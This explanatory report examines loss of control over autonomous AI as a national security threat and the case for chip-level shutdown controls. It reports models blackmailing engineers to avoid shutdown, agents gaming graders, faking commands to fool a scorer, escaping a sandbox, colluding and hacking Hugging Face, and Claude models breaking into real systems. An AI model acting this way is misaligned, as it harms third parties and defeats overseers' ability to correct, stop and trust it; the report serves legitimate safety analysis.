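# Loss of control over fully autonomous AI systems as a national security threat

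## What loss of control means and how the argument runs

Loss of control means that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Some researchers and security analysts think this could harm a whole country, and some of them conclude that governments need a way to stop AI systems through the chips they run on. That conclusion depends on separate claims about machine learning, security, law and chip design, and a reader could accept some of these claims and doubt others.

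### An agent at work for a week

Suppose a company wants to replace its billing software, a job that would take a programmer about a week. An engineer gives the job to an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, in this case a command line, the company's code and a test copy of its customer database. The engineer states the goal on Monday and comes back on Friday. In between, the agent reads the old code, plans the work, writes the new program, finds that some invoices come out wrong, and tries again. The agent is a fully autonomous AI system because nobody approves its steps along the way. Its autonomy comes as much from how the model is deployed as from the model itself, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window for one customer and run unattended for another.

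The core of the agent is a very large set of numbers called the model weights. The developer, the organization that made the model, produced them through training, a long computation that for the most capable models can occupy more than 100,000 advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Running the finished model, which engineers call serving it, takes far less computation. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on emergency shutdowns, points out that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Because the weights are a file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

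The billing company is the deployer, the party that runs the model for some purpose. It probably owns none of the hardware and instead rents time in a data center on AI chips, which are processors specialized for training and running models. Each chip carries firmware, low-level software that starts the chip and governs its basic functions. The agent cannot run without this firmware, though the engineer has no reason to think about it. If the chips stop computing, the agent stops unless another copy is running elsewhere.

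An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that picks and attacks its own targets, raises a different concern from the billing agent. The drone is built to do harm in a fairly narrow setting, and the fear is that it will hit the wrong people or escalate a conflict. The billing agent's developer made it to do almost any kind of computer work, and the fear is that such broad ability could end up serving ends that nobody chose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for security hardware on AI chips, lists loss of control and the unsafe weaponization of AI as separate risks, but adds that even a momentary loss of control could be catastrophic in a military system. The assurances that states might seek from one another also differ. In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),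 the examples for drones are a human in the loop and respect for the laws of war, while those for general-purpose models concern training, testing and supervision.

### Where loss of control begins

The definition at the start comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). It describes situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording and distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure, because in those two cases there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

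The billing agent can illustrate all three. If a thief instructs it to copy customers' card numbers, that is misuse, and the police look for the thief. If it bills every customer twice, that is a malfunction, and the engineer switches it off and the company sends refunds. Loss of control would begin if the engineer tried to switch it off and could not, perhaps because the agent had opened accounts elsewhere without the company's knowledge and was still running from them.

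Loss of control can begin in several ways, and it can overlap with misuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, allows that it could start from misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives that nobody intended, or from a "pure malfunction". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly agentic systems. Such a release would be misuse, and it would also become a loss of control if nobody, including the person who released the system, could later call it back. Whether an event counts as loss of control therefore depends much less on its original cause than on whether anyone can still direct or stop the system.

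Even a misaligned system might stay under control if safety measures are sufficient, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). The paper also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate so many decisions that they can no longer follow them. The argument for an emergency stop is mainly about the active kind. A society that had slowly come to depend on its AI systems would have trouble using such a stop.

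RAND's wording does not specify how severe the situation must be, and other bodies set different thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that, read literally, this would include failures that already happen, although they doubt that the drafters meant it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control much more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats the costly and impossible cases as separate planning problems, because only defenses put in place beforehand can help when recovery is impossible.

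Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to AI systems far below superintelligence. Their complaint seems fair, but the definition is too broad to help a government decide when to declare an emergency because, as Chin and colleagues say, losses of this sort have long been possible.

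### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to classify the scenarios people describe as loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these 12 along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing further actions by the AI system and halting the damage already under way. They used the results to derive three degrees of loss of control.

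| Degree | Harm and containment | Example in Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | In a fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow down until people take systems offline |
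| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Human extinction |

The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control comes from American disaster planning. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), from the Department of Homeland Security, lists the hazards most likely to test the country's preparedness and, for some of them, sets a minimum level of damage for a "national-level event". That minimum is $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion figure, about $1.4 billion after inflation, as their lower boundary and existential catastrophe as their upper one. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two and four ended in extinction. Because none fell below the lower boundary, they infer that "loss of control" should not cover the everyday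 failures of present systems.

The terms are useful, but the numbers used to apply them are rough. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic loss for both axes of their chart. The chart therefore cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or one that does little damage but cannot be stopped. An agent that kept copying itself from server to server without yet harming anyone would be an example of the second kind, and a security agency would surely want to know about it. The billion-dollar threshold is also a choice, and the government's list sets a lower one for cyberattacks with physical effects, which become national-level events at $100 million in losses or a single death. An AI agent that disabled a water plant and killed one person could therefore do enough damage to be a national-level event on that list and still count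 as a deviation when measured by economic loss. The lack of small scenarios may reflect what authors find worth writing up more than what is likely to happen, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate likelihood.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

With these terms in place, the argument for chip controls runs as follows.

1. Developers may fail to control fully autonomous AI systems.
2. An uncontrolled system could do harm on a national scale.
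3. The existing ways of stopping such a system are unreliable.
4. Chips offer a more dependable point of control.

Different authors defend different parts of this, and a good case for one part lends little support to the others.

Whether developers will fail is disputed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, by how well each study measured what it set out to measure. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study met their standard for a stronger finding that one of these properties was present, largely because the experiments took place in artificial settings. They also warn that a realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be one that no responsible researcher could run, so some of the weakness in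 the evidence is to be expected whether or not models have these properties. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be.

Developers can lose control of a system without putting a country in danger. The agent that wiped the database ignored its instructions, but the harm went no further than a deviation. To threaten a country, a system would need access to something that matters, the skill to exploit it, and enough time before anyone responded. Someone could therefore accept that AI systems will often ignore their instructions and still expect nearly all such events to remain minor.

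Colgan and colleagues give the most detailed defense of the claim about existing methods. They list six escalating responses, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the electrical grid, and describe a way each could fail. They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly enough. However, part of the problem they identify is a gap in law and institutions, and a legislature could close some of that gap without any change to the chips.

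Even if every current method failed, that would not show that controlling chips works better. The case for chips is that governments can restrict the supply of physical hardware, while people can copy data and algorithms freely. O'Gara and colleagues add that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication, and that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for those chips could therefore have little effect on the rest of the economy. But many of the hardware mechanisms needed to enforce such rules do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones most necessary for verifying an international treaty were also the least mature.

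The steps of the argument are also in tension. If developers can easily shut a system down, nobody has a reason to redesign chips. But a system capable enough to defeat every other safeguard might defeat this one too, either by breaking the chip or by influencing the people in charge of it. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce those who would otherwise order a shutdown. The argument is probably strongest for systems that can evade their operators but not a well-designed hardware control. Colgan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about power cuts, which they think would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

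### From smugglers to software

Proposals for chip controls predate the loss-of-control argument for them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a January report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed the danger to irresponsible people who might use AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or new biological weapons. It identified enforcing export controls as the most promising early use of the chips it proposed, at a time when smugglers were already moving AI chips across borders. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) had a similar emphasis that April. It proposed chips that would stop working without a license from a regulator, to enforce export rules and prevent unregulated training of potentially dangerous models.

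Loss of control became more prominent in the chip literature in 2025, though authors differed on how much weight to give it. Petrie and colleagues gave it its own section and called it potentially among the most severe risks from advanced AI, while describing all the risks on their list as speculative to some degree. O'Gara and colleagues considered misuse, weaponization and strategic instability the clearest and most immediate dangers, and loss of control a more distant one. By September of that year, Petrie (2025) was citing it alongside misuse in the opening sentence of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* as a reason to build an off-switch into the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) criticized earlier proposals for guarding mainly against unauthorized people, and treated the AI model itself as a possible adversary.

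That change makes the engineering problem harder. A control against smuggling can work by refusing to serve someone who should never have had the chip. The billing agent's deployer rents its chips lawfully, so the license would still be valid when the agent slipped out of control. Someone would have to notice the loss of control and then refuse to issue the next license.

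## Why developers might fail to control an autonomous system

Developers could lose control of an AI system without intending to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes three ways people could lose control. In the first, erosion of control, companies and armies depend on automated decisions so heavily that people no longer have meaningful authority. In the second, someone deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards. In the third, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and advance faster than their safeguards.

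O'Gara and colleagues make a different distinction, close to the one between passive and active loss of control. They separate the danger of people voluntarily handing decisions to AI to stay competitive, for which they cite Hendrycks (2023), from that of agents deliberately seeking power in ways their developers never intended, for which they cite Carlsmith (2022). Power-seeking agents are harder to explain, since someone must first show how a company could build one by accident.

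### What training rewards

A developer cannot write a goal into a model's weights the way an engineer writes a rule into billing software. The model first learns to predict text. It then practices tasks while an automated grader scores its attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This second stage is reinforcement learning. For the billing agent, the grader might run 500 sample invoices and count the correct totals. The worry can be put in four lines:

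1. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, but does not directly set the aim behind it.
2. Several different aims can produce the same high-scoring behavior.
3. Those aims can lead to different behavior in situations that training did not cover.
4. A system can therefore behave well throughout training and pursue something else after release.

Simple AI systems can learn something other than what their developers intended. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Similarly, an agent that aims to produce correct invoices and one that aims to pass the tests would get identical scores until one of the sample invoices contained a mistake. It is less clear how often large language models pick up unintended aims, and how much it matters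 when they do.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one unintended aim, pleasing the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots from successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to raise capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

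Each copy then received a coding job and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to finish the job. A model that cares most about what its developer wants should break the promise more often when the leaders in the documents want the task done, and a model that cares most about the grader should break it more often when the grader in the documents wants the task done.

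The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at a high rate before it saw any invented documents, so the 9 percent is more informative than the 87. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen a mostly honest model, and could not have told from its score whether it would stay honest once nobody was grading.

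A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the model's choices among users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed much less. The growth was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. Højmark and colleagues also examined an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On one style choice, its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 points to 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

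Unlike the coin and X-ray examples, these results support the second and third premises with evidence from a real company's training run. They are much weaker evidence about released products, because the o3 snapshots lacked the safety training that normally comes before release, and nearly all the tests involved code. A model that seeks its grader's approval is also different from one that resists its operators, and it may be quite docile as long as somebody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues worry mainly about what it would do when oversight is absent or flawed, or when it seeks approval only as a means to some other end.

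Making training more varied, which developers would normally do to stop narrow tricks from working, may not help here. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

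### Teaching behavior that carries over

The argument so far would be much weaker if developers could reliably train models to behave well in new situations. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In response, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what had gone wrong and which training would fix it. Their paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, describes the most detailed public attempt to teach a model good conduct that carries over to new situations.

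Researchers considered three explanations for Claude 4's misbehavior in dilemmas where it acted as an agent with tools: training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, the behavior had spread from some other part of training, or safety training had left a gap. They came to favor the third explanation, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat conversations. They think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from human writing, much of it science fiction. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

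Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Added training | Size | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
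| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of the right choice, in situations very like the test, barely helped. The last row is more surprising because its examples were ordinary conversations in which the person had the dilemma and the AI had no tools to act with. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal, since misbehavior rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving well together cut the rate of blackmail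 from 65 percent to 19 percent.

Another drawback of training on close copies of the test was that it lowered the blackmail score without reducing misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. A developer who relied on the blackmail score alone would have thought the problem was solved.

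*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also shows why the same examples can teach different lessons. Before the usual alignment training, which aims to instill the conduct the developer wants, the researchers gave models documents discussing how they ought to behave. Two models given different documents could then come out of identical alignment training with different values. This is the same effect described in the first premise of the argument, but here the researchers use it to their advantage.

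This work is good evidence against the view that developers can only suppress symptoms, but it has limits. The experiments used small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, the kind of problem Højmark and colleagues measured. They also cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months later, in December, for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

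The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over remarkably well, and developers mostly find out which training does by trying it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and writes online as evhub, has similarly mixed views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

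### Why a machine might resist being stopped

If an agent has the wrong aim, the company can still switch it off, unless the agent resists. The usual explanation of why it might resist is instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known account of it in 2012. An agent that plans will choose steps that make success more likely. For almost any goal, success is more likely if the agent keeps running, has money and computing power, and avoids interference. A sufficiently capable planner will therefore tend to seek these things, unless its training or the goal itself rules them out.

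The strength of this argument depends on the agent's job. The billing agent has a week's work to do. Opening secret accounts with another cloud provider would take time, might fail and would probably get the project canceled, so a competent planner would just fix the invoices. The argument is stronger when the goal has no natural end, when the agent is good enough to avoid detection, and when somebody is about to interfere.

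Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this whole account is mistaken. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that humans and other animals evolved drives to survive and compete, but that machines did not evolve and so will have no such drives unless somebody builds them in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone has switched it off. The robot would therefore have a reason to protect itself even without a fear of death, provided it understood that being switched off would keep it from its goal. LeCun has answered that this reason would disappear once the coffee arrived, and that engineers would be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His answer is reasonable if engineers can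 put safeguards into the objective, but the training experiments suggest that they cannot do this directly. They can reward safe behavior, and then have to check what the system has learned.

The blackmail tests provide some support for both sides. In one test, the model had the goal of serving American interests, and its written reasoning included the objection that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is nearly identical to the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot example. But Kutasov and colleagues trace the behavior largely to stories in the training data, which would make it closer to imitation than to calculation. After training on ethical advice, the model's reasoning described its own shutdown as a legitimate company decision, so the tendency was neither innate nor permanent. LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to survive,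 but a system trained on human writing and then rewarded for finishing tasks may still not let people stop it. A system can also cause harm without wanting to survive. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to real computer systems partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### Why passing tests may not be enough

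Developers could accept this uncertainty if tests before release reliably caught systems that behave badly. But if a system can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, its results will look better than its behavior after release. A developer may then release a system it cannot control.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead of telling a model in its instructions what the grader preferred, because the model might have recognized a test and acted on what it thought the testers wanted. In one example they give, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. They picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often. Recognizing a test makes the results misleading only if the system then behaves differently.

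Developers can check on a model by reading its written reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, though neither its instructions nor its written reasoning had mentioned one. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

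Even a system that never recognizes a test can fail too rarely for testers to notice. Suppose that a serious failure occurs in one task per million, and that each task is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of failure in one task, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one failure in a day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Over a week it is 99.9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was no higher than one in a million, a tester would have to watch about three million tasks without seeing a failure. That is not feasible for long tasks, like the week of work on the billing software.

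The assumption of independence is doubtful, since every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. A faulty update or an unusual kind of request could set off many failures at once. If the average stays at one failure a day, but the failures come in groups of 100 on one day in every 100, the chance of any failure on a given day drops from 63 percent to 1 percent. But when failures do occur, engineers have to deal with 100 of them together, and they may have concluded from the long quiet period beforehand that there was nothing to fear.

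Most serious failures would also not become a loss of control. An agent that deletes a database has failed badly, but its operator can still stop it. To escape control, an agent would have to keep acting against its operator's wishes, have access to somewhere else to run, and go unnoticed long enough to get there. If one serious failure in 10,000 met all these conditions, one failure a day would lead to a loss of control about once in 27 years. With 100 million tasks and 100 failures a day, it would happen about once in 100 days. The one in 10,000 is only illustrative, and nobody knows the real rate. It would presumably rise as agents become more capable, so a good record with today's systems is only a rough guide to the risk from future ones.

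Developers could also lose control because someone deliberately releases an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person is enough to unleash a capable agent without safeguards, and that if many people have access to such agents, one of them will probably do it. Someone already tried with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. This scenario doesn't require an AI to develop harmful goals of its own, because a human supplies the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that after a single release of a powerful system "there may be no wrestling back control", but this claim is weaker because it assumes that defenders have no comparable system with which to respond.

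### Handing over decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition can erode human control of AI even without a misaligned system or a malicious person. A company that refuses to let AI guide its decisions will lose ground to rivals that allow it. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need still more AI to keep up. People then lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. People can lose effective control this way even if each decision is sensible.

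Suppose the billing company keeps two programmers who understand the old system. In the first year, it can reverse its decision at some cost. If it lets them go, and five years later its prices, contracts and tax filings all depend on agents, it can still switch the agents off but has no practical way to reverse the decision.

Competition can also make developers and governments accept a greater risk of sudden loss of control. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a company or state that suspects its rivals of breaking safety rules has a reason to break them too. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 percent if the alternative seemed to be defeat. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.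 By their account, he set that limit after Germany's defeat had ended the race with the Nazis. The example suggests that people can be very careful when they believe they have time, but it is little evidence of how officials would act under pressure.

The main objection is that organizations adopt technology more slowly than this scenario implies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations change. Two of them argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that safety concerns can delay adoption in some fields until decades after invention. Hospitals and banks, for example, have regulators, insurers and lawyers with reasons to keep a human in charge.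 On this view, institutions will limit the autonomy of AI systems well before society comes to depend on them.

The argument from slow adoption is a good reply to the idea that erosion is inevitable. It works less well against the other routes, because a slow average pace does not restrain the least cautious user. A software company can already let an agent run unattended, and an AI developer can do so inside its own laboratory without asking any regulator. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption alone. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, think institutions need serious reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

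### AI systems that do AI research

The last route also begins in the AI developer's own laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Their argument then has three premises. First, AI systems may change faster than people can check them. Second, each generation helps design the next, so control over later generations depends on control over the first, and present safeguards are only partly reliable. Third, nobody can safely rehearse the later stages to learn from mistakes. They conclude that if this recursion runs at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

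The first premise depends on whether AI can do such research alone, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that it cannot yet. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Both findings cover only one year's systems in a fast-moving field, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models.

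Losing control may not be the default outcome, because AI systems that speed up AI research could also work on safety. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable. If safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, people might keep control of AI development.

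Kutasov and colleagues found that training can improve a test score without reducing misbehavior in broader audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. Much of the work of making a model more capable has a checkable answer, such as whether code runs faster or a score goes up. Judging whether a new model will behave well in untested situations is far more open-ended. AI could therefore speed up building new systems well before it speeds up checking them.

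## What tests and real incidents have shown

The evidence that Uuk and colleagues found weak came largely from artificial experiments. In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed cases in which agents had broken into real organizations' computers, tried to deceive real people or switched off real safeguards. Most of these cases began in tests of hacking ability, for which developers turn off some protections to see how much a model can do.

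### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet connection. About 95 percent of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards reduced.

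The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. They used the service as a message board, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Much of what they did next was meant to fool this scorer, although as far as outside investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

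METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to help the group by running experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

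About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with flaws in the company's software. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts described it as an attempt to get the test's answers. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

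People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI gives the sequence in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the package service. |
| May 26 | Agents have found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of the message board activity. |
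| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | Agents' activity has crashed the service, and staff discover that agents have administrator control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents set up a new message board a day later. |
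| July 11–13 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security breach. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own research computers, and then to the Hugging Face attack. |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (2026), citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had passed and the FBI knew about it. The attack faded without OpenAI's help. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20, disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

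By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained company credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

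METR's account has two important weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events up to July 13. This excluded the break-in at OpenAI's own research computers, which reached its most serious stage on July 19 and which outsiders know about only from OpenAI's account.

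METR also found that agents faked actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, appearing to run one command while running another. All the examples it found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But the same method could fool a human reader too.

OpenAI's agents had organized themselves in this way before. Earlier in the year, a swarm of them had hijacked a German wiki site, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

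### Claude on the open internet

Nine days after OpenAI announced its incident, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth and reassessed the others in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In every case the model had a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and the connection was open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

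- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real.
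- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic learned of all this by searching old transcripts. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that such behavior is rare, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of possible internet access, and a model without it could hardly have attacked anyone outside.

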